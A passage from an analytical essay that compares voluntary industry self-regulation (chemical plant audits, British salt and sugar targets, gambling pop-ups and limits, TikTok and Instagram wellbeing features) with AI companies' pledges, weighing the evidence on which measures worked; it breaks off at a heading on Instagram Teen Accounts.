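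The benefit may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among participants. The code may have had most of its effect early, or other companies may have caught up.

### Independent auditors

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. By then government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Much of the code was therefore no longer voluntary, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. Mandatory certification began in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits,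 and they have to renew their certificates every three years.

The published version of *Third-Party Certification* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared Responsible Care participants with other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In a sample of 1,460 facilities, Li and colleagues also found no significant effect on accidents.

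The most likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not how much it pollutes, so a company with unambitious goals can pass if its system is well documented. Certification can still help in other settings. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies which found that facilities with a similar certificate, ISO 14001, cut pollution more than others.

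King and Lenox had called for informed outsiders who could also impose penalties, citing the American nuclear industry as an example. Its self-regulatory body twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association's auditors had no comparable power behind them.

The American Chemistry Council still presents the code as a success. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise since 2017, alongside a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting. The sulphur oxide measure also changed, from the fall in total emissions in the 2024 edition to the fall in emissions intensity in the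 2025 edition. Even a steady decline would be little evidence of the code's effect without figures for non-members, whose emissions also fell in the 1990s.

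## Food: Britain's voluntary salt and sugar targets

Britain's salt programme is probably the best evidence that a voluntary scheme can do measurable good. From 2003 food companies took a large share of the salt out of bread, breakfast cereals and other processed foods, and adults' salt intake fell. The British government set a numerical target for each kind of food and checked companies' progress, whereas Responsible Care had asked chemical companies only for an "ongoing reduction" of no particular size.

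Too much salt raises blood pressure, which makes strokes and heart disease more likely. *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?* (Charlton, Webster and Kowal, 2014) reports that about 80% of the salt in the British diet came from processed food, which limited how much people could cut by adding less salt themselves. In 1994 government advisers recommended reducing the average intake to 6 grams a day. The Department of Health rejected the advice in 1996, and salt researchers responded by founding a campaign group, Consensus Action on Salt and Health. *Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015) is an insiders' account of this history. MacGregor chairs the group, and the other two belong to it or work for it.

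The campaigners found an ally in the Food Standards Agency, which the government had created in 2000 after the outbreak of mad cow disease. Ministers did not control the agency, and its board decided policy in open meetings. It adopted salt reduction as a policy in 2003.

### A target for every kind of food

The agency started from an average salt intake of 9.5 grams a day and worked out where the salt came from. White bread supplied 10.3% of it, bacon and ham 8.1%, and breakfast cereals 4.9%. To get the average down to 6 grams, companies would have to remove 40% of the salt in the food supply, and households would have to cut the salt they added themselves by a similar proportion. No single food supplied enough salt to meet the target by changing that food alone, so almost all foods had to change.

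In 2006 the agency published salt targets for companies to meet by 2010, covering 85 categories of food. Each target meant a cut of roughly 10% to 20%, and a review after two years would set the next cut. The agency chose levels that the less salty products in each category had already reached, so companies could not easily claim that the targets were impossible.

Common targets also dealt with a commercial problem. A baker who cuts salt alone may lose customers to a saltier loaf, but if every baker cuts it slowly and together, customers can't switch to a saltier one and may not notice the change. This lowers *k*, the term used earlier for the cost of keeping the promise. MacGregor and colleagues knew of no company that had reported losing sales. An AI company whose safer chatbot is less popular than its rivals' has much the same problem, and its own pledge can't solve it.

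Outsiders could see which companies were keeping up. The agency published individual companies' commitments and kept a database of salt levels in processed food, while the campaigners ran their own product surveys and took the results to the press. The agency also advertised to the public. Within a year the share of people who knew the recommended salt limit rose from 3% to 34%, and some companies began to boast about their low-salt products.

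### How serious the threat was

In July 2003 Melanie Johnson, the public health minister, told Parliament that there were "no plans" to legislate "at present" (Hansard, 2003). But The Grocer reported that in November she told a "salt summit" that some foods could carry a "high in salt" label unless the industry produced targets. Retailers offered to cut salt by 25% over five years in nine categories of own-label food.

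Johnson later rejected the industry's plans as inadequate. The Caterer's *Government tells food industry to rethink salt reduction plans* reported that she gave companies until 18 September 2004 to improve them or face possible warning labels. Trade bodies complained to the health secretary that they were "astounded" by the suggestion that they had not cooperated, according to Food Manufacture's *Minister gives industry September deadline for action plans on salt* (2004).

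The threat was therefore mostly of mandatory labels, at least at first, rather than legal limits on salt. That may have made it more believable, since a label is much simpler to impose than a legal limit on each of 85 kinds of food. The companies were presumably trying to forestall regulation, as the chemical industry had, and economists have a theory of why threats lead companies to act voluntarily. But unlike the chemical industry, which wrote its own code, Britain's food companies had a public agency deciding how much action would be enough.

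### Measuring salt in people

The agency checked whether people were eating less salt by measuring the sodium in their urine, rather than relying on companies' figures. About 93% of the sodium that people swallow leaves the body that way. Volunteers from a random sample collect all their urine for 24 hours. They also take tablets of a harmless marker substance, and if too little of it appears in the urine, the laboratory discards the collection as incomplete. Each 17.1 millimoles of sodium counts as a gram of salt, so the average of 143 millimoles in the 2018/19 survey equals about 8.4 grams a day.

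MacGregor and colleagues report that average daily salt intake fell by 15%, from 9.5 grams in 2003 to 8.1 grams in 2011. Public Health England, the government agency that later ran the surveys, reported a smaller fall, from 8.8 grams in 2005/06 to 8.5 grams in 2011 and 8.0 grams in 2014. The two figures for 2011 probably differ because statisticians later adjusted the results for a change in laboratory instruments.

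Food also became less salty over the same period. The salt in bread fell by about 20% between 2001 and 2011. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* gives reductions of 57% for breakfast cereals and 25% for sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011. Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall in intake came from new recipes and how much from the advertising, because both happened at once across the whole country. But most salt comes from processed food, so the new recipes probably caused much of the fall.

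The benefit to health is less certain. The agency and a government health institute estimated that salt reduction prevented about 9,000 deaths a year from strokes and heart disease. But deaths from these causes had been falling since the 1980s, so the decline alone can't confirm the estimate.

### The Responsibility Deal

A coalition government took office in 2010, and its health secretary, Andrew Lansley, moved nutrition policy from the agency to his department. In 2011 he launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies signed pledges and reported on their own progress. He reluctantly kept the agency's salt targets for 2012 but refused to set new ones for 2014. Most of the health groups that had joined the Deal walked out, which left the food industry dominating the committee that oversaw food pledges.

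Companies faced no penalty for breaking a pledge or declining to sign one. When the department finally published new salt targets in 2014, for companies to meet by 2017, Unilever, Kellogg's and McDonald's did not sign up. Competitors were no longer working to the same targets, and companies that did nothing could benefit from whatever goodwill the others earned. Companies also negotiated a weaker pledge on calories, under which they would report "actions" rather than "progress", making symbolic adoption easy.

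In a 2019 study, Anthony Laverty and colleagues tried to measure the damage. They compared the trends in salt intake from urine surveys before and after the Deal. Before 2011, men's intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year and women's by 0.12 grams. Afterwards the yearly falls shrank by almost half, to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. They then simulated the English population under each trend. In the simulation, the slower trend led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. They projected another 26,000 and 3,800 by 2025 if nothing changed.

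These numbers depend heavily on an assumption about what would have happened without the Deal, which nobody can observe. The main simulation assumed that intake would have kept falling in a straight line to 5.8 grams a day by 2025, below a target Britain has never come near. When the researchers assumed that the fall would level off, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases up to 2018 dropped to 6,100. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes of University College London called the assumption plausible but "impossible to verify". Tom Sanders of King's College London, who had consulted for food companies, thought the health benefits looked far too large for such a modest change in salt.

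I think the timing is a bigger problem, because the study had only two surveys from after the change, and one was from 2011, the year the Deal began. *National Diet and Nutrition Survey* (Ashford, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has a longer series. The table leaves out three small surveys, and its figures are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary averages because they give less weight to a few very heavy salt eaters.

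| Survey | Adults | Salt intake (grams a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 445 | 8.1 |
| 2008/09 | 688 | 7.5 |
| 2011/12 | 725 | 7.7 |
| 2014 | 689 | 7.2 |
| 2018/19 | 596 | 7.5 |

Only the first drop between consecutive surveys is statistically significant. The trend is flat from 2008/09 onwards, which suggests that progress may have stalled two or three years before the Deal, while the Food Standards Agency was still in charge. Fitting a straight line through the earlier surveys would hide this and attribute the whole slowdown to the Deal. The slowdown may also have had other causes, since the advertising campaign ended in 2009 and companies had probably made the easiest cuts first.

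*Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* reports that the sodium people recorded in food diaries fell by 16% between 2008/09 and 2016/17, so food may have kept getting less salty under the Deal. Diaries are less reliable than urine tests, though, because people forget what they ate and rarely know how much salt they add. The Deal certainly didn't restart the decline, but it is much harder to establish whether the Deal stopped it.

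### Sugar: a target for food and a tax on drinks

The government tried numerical targets again in 2016, when it asked companies to cut the sugar in ten categories of food by 20% by 2020, and a public agency tracked the results. According to the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), food from shops had 3.5% less sugar per 100 grams by 2020, and food from cafés and restaurants had 0.2% less than in 2017. Sugar content fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals but only 0.9% in chocolate. It fell by 10.1% in sweet spreads, largely because people bought more peanut butter. The total amount of sugar sold in these foods rose by 7.1%, partly because people ate more at home during the pandemic.

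Soft drinks did far better. The government announced a levy on sugary drinks in 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. Between 2015 and 2020, the sales-weighted average sugar content of the drinks it covers fell by 46%.

The levy starts at 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and has a higher rate from 8 grams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells 100 million litres a year of a drink containing 5.5 grams, and the levy is 20p a litre. The company owes £20 million a year, but would owe nothing if it cut the sugar to 4.9 grams. If the tax were proportional to sugar content, the same change would reduce a £20 million bill by only about £2.2 million. The threshold gives a company just above it a strong reason to get below it, but no reason to cut sugar further.

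Companies responded much as this reasoning predicts. Sales of drinks with 5 to 8 grams fell by more than four-fifths and sales of those above 8 grams more than halved, while sales of drinks under 5 grams grew by over 1.5 billion litres. Some of this shift came from shoppers switching brands rather than companies changing recipes. Oxford University researchers found that the sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 29% between 2015 and 2018, so much of the change came before or soon after the levy began.

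Cigarette makers had also designed their products around an official number, and smokers gained nothing. The levy worked better because it is based on the sugar in the drink itself, and people can't get more sugar from a bottle by drinking it differently. They could have drunk more, and sales did rise by 21.3%, but the sugar that households bought in these drinks still fell by 28% to 38%, depending on social group.

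Comparing food with drinks is somewhat unfair to the voluntary programme, because a drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener, but in a biscuit or a chocolate bar sugar also provides much of the bulk. Bottled milk drinks count against the view that only a tax works. The levy did not cover them, yet companies had cut their sugar by 29.7% by 2020, against a voluntary target of 20% by 2021. The companies may have feared losing their exemption, or the change may have been easy.

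### Why the early salt programme worked better

| Scheme | Target | Who checked | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt programme, 2003 to 2010 | 85 categories, by 2010 | Independent agency and campaigners | Threat of warning labels or regulation |
| Responsibility Deal, 2011 to 2017 | Salt targets for 2012, then 2017 | Mostly the companies | None |
| Sugar programme, 2016 to 2020 | 20% by 2020 | Public agency | No set penalty |
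| Soft drinks levy, from 2018 | Below 5 grams | Tax authority | Tax on every litre |

The successful phase of the salt programme had a numerical target, a deadline, an outside monitor and a threat. The sugar programme had the first three but achieved little, which suggests the threat was especially important. Four schemes are too few to prove this, and salt is also easier than sugar to remove without anyone noticing.

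Britain's salt scheme is still voluntary. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026) counts 108 targets for different categories of food. In July 2025 the government promised to make large food businesses report how healthy their sales are and meet targets for improving them. Some companies told ministers that the new rules would backfire, saying they were already making food healthier, according to a June 2026 report (Armstrong, *Government warned 'unworkable' new healthy food rules will backfire*). But in September 2026 Danone and Carlsberg's British soft drinks business backed mandatory reporting (FoodNavigator, *Carlsberg Britvic and Danone spearhead calls for mandatory health reporting in UK*). They and several other companies also promised to publish their figures before any law required it. A company whose products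 compare well has something to gain from a rule that binds its rivals, as DuPont did with its refrigerants.

By 12 November 2026 the government had not published its consultation on the plan. The Obesity Health Alliance's *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time* (2026) describes a letter in which 68 health organisations and experts urged ministers to publish the consultation and bring in the policy before the next election.

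## Gambling: pop-up messages, spending limits and warning slogans

Online casinos earn more the longer their customers play, and some of them interrupt a long session to ask whether the customer wants to stop. ChatGPT's break reminders work in much the same way, so gambling offers the closest available test of them. Casinos also record every bet, which lets researchers see what players did after a message appeared.

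Gambling companies have often relied on measures that leave the decision to the customer, such as messages, optional spending limits and slogans, whereas British food companies could take salt out of bread without asking shoppers to do anything. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) puts the number of adults with a gambling problem in Great Britain at between 1.0 and 1.5 million, and says the industry relies particularly on a small proportion of high-spending customers. An operator could lose a lot of revenue if a tool restrained those customers, but would lose very little if it worked only on occasional players.

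### A message after 1,000 games

In 2011 the Austrian gambling site win2day introduced a pop-up for anyone who played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. It showed the number of games played and asked whether the player wanted to continue. Pressing "no" closed the game. In *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective*, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) compared 400,000 randomly chosen sessions from before the pop-up was introduced with 400,000 from after. Only about 1% of sessions reached 1,000 games.

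The operator adopted a longer message, written by Auer and Griffiths, in September 2013. It added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise with time and that a break often helps. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared the new message with the old one, using 800,000 sessions for each.

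| Message | Sessions reaching 1,000 games | Ended at the 1,000th game | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first study) | 4,220 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Original (first study) | 4,205 | 45 | 1.1% |
| Original (second study) | 11,232 | 75 | 0.7% |
| Reworded (second study) | 11,878 | 169 | 1.4% |

The original message made people nine times as likely to stop at that point, and the new wording doubled that rate. Even with the new wording, about 986 of every 1,000 long sessions continued.

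The starting rate was tiny partly because the researchers counted only sessions that ended at exactly the 1,000th game, and few people stop at any particular game. If five sessions had also ended at each of the ten games before the 1,000th and the ten after, the message would have raised the total across all 21 games from 105 to 145. The same 40 extra sessions would then be an increase of 38% instead of 800%.

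The pop-up almost certainly caused those sessions to end, because the number of sessions ending jumped at the 1,000th game and was nearly the same just before and after it. But neither study measured whether the people who stopped lost less money or came back an hour later. Of the 71 players who stopped after the original message in the second study, 59 had ignored it in at least one other session. The message may also have become less effective as players got used to it, since its success rate was lower in the second study than in the first, although the samples came from different periods.

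Malischnig, who conceived the first study, worked for the site's operator. She and her co-authors still reported that the message influenced only a small number of gamblers. Auer and Griffiths acknowledged that some readers would call such messages ineffective, but argued that pop-ups help a few people and can work alongside other tools. That is a fair reason to keep an inexpensive message, but like a chatbot's break reminder, it reveals little about the company behind it.

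Other research on pop-ups is mixed. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviews nine studies of generic messages, several of which found no benefit. In one study, negative messages and messages that encouraged self-evaluation were associated with more gambling. In another, warnings restrained people who were winning but not those who were losing, who may need the help more.

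### Breaks that players cannot skip

Norsk Tipping, Norway's national gambling operator, imposed a mandatory 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. In a spring 2020 trial, it randomly assigned some players to breaks of 5 or 15 minutes but kept about 60% on the usual break because of concerns about customer satisfaction.

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, found that players given longer mandatory breaks also waited longer to resume after the break ended. Among players who normally returned quickly, the 15-minute break increased this voluntary pause by an estimated 1,863%, or roughly three minutes from a typical pause of about 10 seconds.

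An earlier analysis of the trial found that longer breaks did not change how much people bet once they resumed. Most of the effect on pauses disappeared when the 90-second break returned, except among people who had been given more than nine 15-minute breaks. About 97% of players in every group were still active afterwards, so the longer breaks apparently drove few customers away. A company with more competitors might lose more customers. Hopfgartner and colleagues warned that an operator could misuse such research by deliberately choosing weak tools to look responsible.

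A mandatory hour-long break had a larger immediate effect. In August 2021 the online operator Skillonnet began locking British customers out for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it, covering 2,994 occasions when a player reached ten deposits. The share of players who made no further deposit that day rose from 27% to 68%, and the share who placed no further bet rose from 0.1% to 45%.

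The deposit figures are the better guide, because someone who has just paid money in will nearly always bet with it. But they may also overstate the effect, because anyone who made a tenth deposit after 11 p.m. could not make another before midnight and so counted as having stopped for the day. The next day, 59% deposited again, compared with 58% before the change, and the share who placed a bet rose from 66% to 71%. The break seems to have ended many binges without reducing gambling the next day. That can still be worthwhile, since people may use the money they didn't lose to pay bills.

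### "When the fun stops, stop"

British operators also put a warning in their advertising. The bookmakers Ladbrokes, William Hill, Coral and Paddy Power set up the Senet Group, which promoted the slogan "When the fun stops, stop". Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *When the FUN stops?* objected that there was no evidence the message would change anyone's behaviour. The industry measured the campaign's success by its reach. According to SBC News' *Senet Group publishes report examining gambling behaviours* (2019), the group's chair said the campaign had reached an estimated 82% of regular gamblers.

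*Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested the slogan's effect in three randomised experiments. In the first, 506 people could accept or refuse small bets on football. Those who saw the slogan took 41.3% of the bets, and those who did not took 37.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling*, a 2020 presentation by Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, lists three industry objections: the message had lacked its usual logos, the stakes were too low and the participants were not gambling with their own money. For the next two experiments, the researchers took current versions of the message from an industry website and gave each participant a £3 bonus for completing an earlier task. Participants could keep the bonus or gamble some or all of it.

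The second experiment used an online roulette game and about 1,500 people. Those who saw the yellow version of the slogan bet 3.64% more of their available money than those who saw none, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00% to 7.27%. A black-and-white version made no credible difference. The third experiment, on football betting with about 1,000 people, found no credible difference either.

The largest difference in each experiment was towards more gambling. This is weak evidence that the slogan does harm, since only the roulette result was statistically credible and its interval starts at zero. The experiments are much better evidence that the slogan does not reduce betting at the time people see it. They could not test whether years of exposure might lead someone to seek help, but operators could have investigated this by randomly varying the message among their own customers. Later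 experiments on the industry's other main slogan, "Take time to think", found no benefit in immediate gambling behaviour.

Companies can also weaken a warning that the law requires. In *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) examined how British online operators displayed compulsory information about the odds. Most used small type, confusing wording or obscure help screens. The rule left the wording and placement to the companies, which allowed them to adopt it only symbolically.

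Better wording helps a little. Games often state a "return to player" such as 93%, which some people take to mean that they will win 93 times in 100. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tested a plainer statement, that players lose £7 on average for every £100 they bet. *Synthesis report* (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that the plainer wording raised the share of people who fully understood the odds from 11% to 14% and lowered the share who chose to play from 75% to 68%.

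The same team tested monthly statements of how much people had gambled. In a simulated casino with over 5,400 participants, the average bet per round was £3.00 without a statement and between £2.79 and £2.95 with one, depending on the design. But when a major bank sent real customers messages encouraging them to use its gambling controls, the messages attracted engagement without changing behaviour, so counting only clicks would have made the trial look successful.

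### Limits that customers can choose

Many gambling sites let people limit how much they deposit or lose. Collerton and colleagues cite an estimate that only 8% of customers use such tools. They found the tools under several layers of menus, while promotions filled the home page. Many customers also assumed that limits were only for people with a gambling problem.

An operator can easily persuade more people to set a limit. Paf, a publicly governed gambling company in Finland's Åland Islands, randomly assigned new customers to be prompted to set a deposit limit at registration, just before their first deposit, or after it, or to get no prompt. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed 4,328 slot players for 90 days.

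| Prompt | Set a limit | Later raised or removed it (share of limit-setters) | Lost money overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 40.6% | 79.2% |
| At registration | 45.0% | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Before first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% | 80.5% |
| After first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% | 77.5% |

The prompts led to up to seven times as many limits but made no detectable difference to losses. Among customers who lost money, those in the prompted groups lost about 8% less on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% less to 7% more, so a large benefit for the typical customer is unlikely.

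The typical customer may have had little need for a limit, since half of all customers gambled on three days or fewer. The result is less certain for the most active tenth, with an interval from about 30% less to 56% more. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit for these customers, who were the most likely to need one.

The limits were also easy to get around. Customers could choose any amount, and those who reached their limit saw a link for changing it, although an increase took seven days to apply. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of Swedish operators' plans for protecting customers, similarly reports that customers could often exceed their limits if they said they could afford to spend more.

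Paf's data also show a clear selection effect. Among customers who had received no prompt and lost money, those who set a limit and kept it lost nearly three times as much as those who set none. Among customers prompted at registration, those who set and kept a limit lost about a third less. People who seek out a limit may already know they are in trouble, while those who set one when prompted at registration may simply be careful. Without the randomised groups, a critic could have cited the first comparison as evidence that limits do harm, and Paf could have used the second to advertise them.

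Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position, but the finding was unfavorable to Paf's product. After registering their plan, the researchers narrowed the analysis to slot players and changed the main measure of losses, and they disclosed both changes. They concluded that companies should not market easily removable limits as a way to reduce harm until someone shows that they work.

Other trials had similar results. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools* describes an Australian trial in which 0.71% of customers who received a message set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who received none. The Behavioural Insights Team worked with the bookmaker bet365 to remove the high suggested amounts from its limit-setting page, and customers then chose limits about 45% lower. This design change is promising, but a lower limit reduces losses only if the customer would otherwise have spent more than that limit.

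### The case for optional tools

The industry's best argument is that tools help the people who choose them. After British bookmakers added optional limits to the gaming machines in their shops in 2014, industry figures showed that about three quarters of players who reached their own spending limit stopped playing. Auer and Griffiths (2022) point to several studies in which voluntary limits reduced later losses. Ivanova and colleagues tested a prompt and said their trial could not show whether keeping to a limit helps.

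Optional tools also avoid imposing limits on the many customers who gamble without serious trouble. In earlier surveys, online gamblers found voluntary limits useful and mandatory ones patronising. Operators add that strict limits could push heavy gamblers towards unlicensed sites with no protections. That risk is real, and an operator's own data cannot show where customers went after they left.

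However, people tend to set optional limits after a bad spell, and many would have cut back anyway, which weakens much of the evidence that the limits work. Even if limits help those who set them, most customers never do, so optional limits can support a wider policy but are unlikely to reduce harm much by themselves.

### Limits that bind

A mandatory limit applies to people who would never have chosen one, but it has to be low enough to matter. The betting company bwin capped its customers' deposits. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of records from 47,000 of those customers and found that only 160, or 0.3%, ever exceeded the cap.

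Norsk Tipping's limit is stricter, preventing customers from losing more than 10,000 kroner (about $1,000) a month online. Auer and Griffiths (2022) cite a review by Delfabbro and King, who judged Norway's mandatory system promising and found that voluntary limits usually had only a modest effect on spending.

A limit also has to cover more than one company. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* contrasts Belgium's limit of €200 a week on each website with Germany's limit of €1,000 a month across all licensed sports betting operators. A Belgian with accounts on five websites could therefore deposit €1,000 a week. According to the paper, operators resist hard limits because these would threaten their survival if a large share of their revenue came from the customers affected.

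Britain's national self-exclusion scheme, GAMSTOP, lets people block themselves from every licensed gambling website for at least six months, and they cannot cancel early. This makes it a much stronger commitment than a spending limit that they can change by clicking a link.

It does not cover unlicensed sites, however, and betting shops run separate schemes that depend on staff recognising the people who have excluded themselves. The benefit is also hard to measure, because people often join when their gambling is at its worst.

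### British rules since 2014

The bookmakers' limits of 2014 did not prevent regulation for long. In 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on the most controversial machines in betting shops from £100 to £2. Its 2023 white paper proposed wider reform of a law dating from 2005, when most betting took place in shops and casinos.

In April 2025 a limit of £5 a spin on online slots came into force, followed in May by a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24. Someone who plays 1,000 games at £5 bets £5,000 and, if the game returns 93%, loses £350 on average. At £20 a spin, they would lose £1,400 on average. Unlike a pop-up, the stake limit lowers the cost of a long session even if the player ignores every warning. But it doesn't stop anyone playing for longer, so a fair evaluation would have to measure total losses as well as stakes.

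A statutory levy also began in April 2025, replacing operators' voluntary donations for research, prevention and treatment. Each company now pays between 0.1% and 1.1% of what it keeps after paying out winnings, depending on its type of business. This gives researchers funding that operators cannot withdraw if they dislike the findings. But researchers still need the operators' data, and Collerton and colleagues recommend making companies contribute to a central database. Neither the levy nor the stake limits have been in force long enough to show whether harm has fallen.

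A rule in force since June 2026 requires online operators to offer every customer a clearly defined deposit limit, but customers don't have to set one. In July the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, confirmed that it would phase in financial risk assessments for high-spending online customers (Dawson, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*).

In September the House of Lords committee urged the government to go much further and impose a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising, describing the present system, which relies partly on self-regulation, as insufficient. The regulator's next step was narrower. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reported that new machines in certain categories must have time and loss limits and display how much the player has won or lost. Existing machines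 are exempt, so a player's protection will depend partly on the machine's age.

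## Social media: time limits, hidden likes and teen accounts

Social networks sell advertising, so, like online casinos, they usually earn more when people stay longer. They introduced break reminders, quiet hours and special settings for teenagers before chatbots did. A whistleblower and several American states have since made public some of the companies' internal experiments with these features and what managers wanted the features to achieve. Outsiders have little evidence of that kind about chatbots.

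### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023, shortly before its chief executive, Shou Chew, testified to Congress, TikTok announced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers. After an hour, the app prompted them for a passcode they had chosen themselves, and entering it let them keep watching for the rest of the day without another interruption. They could also delay the prompt to two hours or switch it off. In its newspaper advertisements, TikTok said that teen accounts "automatically have a daily screen time limit of 60 mins", without mentioning any of these ways around it.

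The Kentucky Attorney General (2024) sued TikTok over this and other features, in a complaint that quotes the company's internal documents. The quotations were under court seal, but NPR published many of them in a report that OPB also ran as *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). They show that teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to about 107 when TikTok tested the prompt. A footnote in the complaint gives the figures in seconds, which differ by 92, or 1.4%.

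That average includes teenagers who used the app for less than an hour and never saw the prompt, so the effect on those who did see it was somewhat larger. But even if only half of the teenagers saw it, those who did would have reduced their use by only about three minutes.

TikTok had three measures of success for the prompt. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was reducing teenagers' time on the app. The company would accept a fall in that time of up to 10%, or about 11 minutes a day, and planned to revisit the design if the fall was bigger. For several other safety features, it would accept a fall of at most 5%.

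Any company would want to review a change that reduced use far more than expected, so a ceiling like this is not sinister by itself. The problem is that TikTok had no matching minimum. According to the complaint, TikTok did not revisit the design when the prompt had almost no effect, although its employees had chosen 60 minutes because much of the recent research recommended an hour a day or less.

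A limit that actually stopped use at 60 minutes would have cut use by far more than the ceiling allowed. If three teenagers used the app for 30, 90 and 210 minutes a day, their average would be 110 minutes. A hard limit would leave them at 30, 60 and 60 minutes, and the average would fall by more than half, to 50.

Chew said in April 2023 that TikTok's goal "is not to optimize and maximize time spent", which is close to what OpenAI said about ChatGPT two years later. According to one of TikTok's internal documents, a business built on advertising encourages maximizing time spent. Another, about its screen-time tools, reads: "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

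TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, according to Newser's *TikTok Docs Show Fast Addiction, Stripping Teens*. That is a fair worry about the quotations, because the state's lawyers chose them to win a case, but less so about the experiment, which TikTok could put in context by publishing the full results. In February 2026 the Scott Circuit Court (2026) refused to dismiss the lawsuit, which lets the case go ahead but doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

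### Why Instagram made hidden likes optional

Meta, which owns Instagram, found that teenagers compared the number of likes on their posts with other people's and felt worse when others had more. In 2019 it began testing a version of Instagram, known internally as Project Daisy, that showed people like counts only on their own posts. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reconstructs the tests from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, disclosed in 2021. The documents show that Meta wanted to reduce pressure on teenagers and to signal that it "cares about wellbeing".

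The table gives the average answers of younger users after seven weeks, with about 2,700 people in each group.

| Survey question | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How much they cared about the likes they received | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often they compared their likes with other people's | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easily they could see which posts were popular | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good they felt when looking at their feed | 3.52 | 3.51 |

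Hiding likes had the effect Meta intended, but only slightly, and made no real difference to how people felt. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023) reports that it also reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature, called the case for it "a judgment call", and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics in its favour. A later document gave the alternative option of blocking the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets, including revenue.

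Instagram finally let people hide like counts in May 2021, through a setting they had to find and turn on. Facebook (2021) said that hiding the counts was "beneficial for some and annoying to others", since people use them to see what is popular.

The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023), which is suing Meta, alleges that the company made hidden likes optional to protect revenue and time spent on the app. Its complaint quotes employees who called hidden likes one of the clearest things Meta could do for wellbeing, and researchers who warned that an optional version was "highly unlikely to be useful". Figures in an internal document from August 2021 support the warning. When people had to turn the setting on, 0.72% of them hid like counts, compared with 35% who left the counts hidden when that was the default.

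The default therefore made a nearly fifty-fold difference. But the same figures support Meta's public explanation, because about 65% of people restored the counts when they could. A company that cared only about its users might reasonably have hidden likes by default, at least for teenagers, and let the majority restore them. Meta chose the version that hardly anyone would use, knowing the cost of the other one. The survey results suggest that users lost less by this than the complaint implies.

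Executives who sincerely support or promise a wellbeing measure can also be overruled. In 2019 several Meta executives backed a ban on photo filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to the Harvard case study. One was Fidji Simo, then head of Facebook, who later promised on OpenAI's behalf that ChatGPT does not optimise for time spent. Massachusetts alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, vetoed the ban in April 2020, citing demand for the filters and saying he had seen no data that they did harm.

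### Testing Instagram's Teen Accounts

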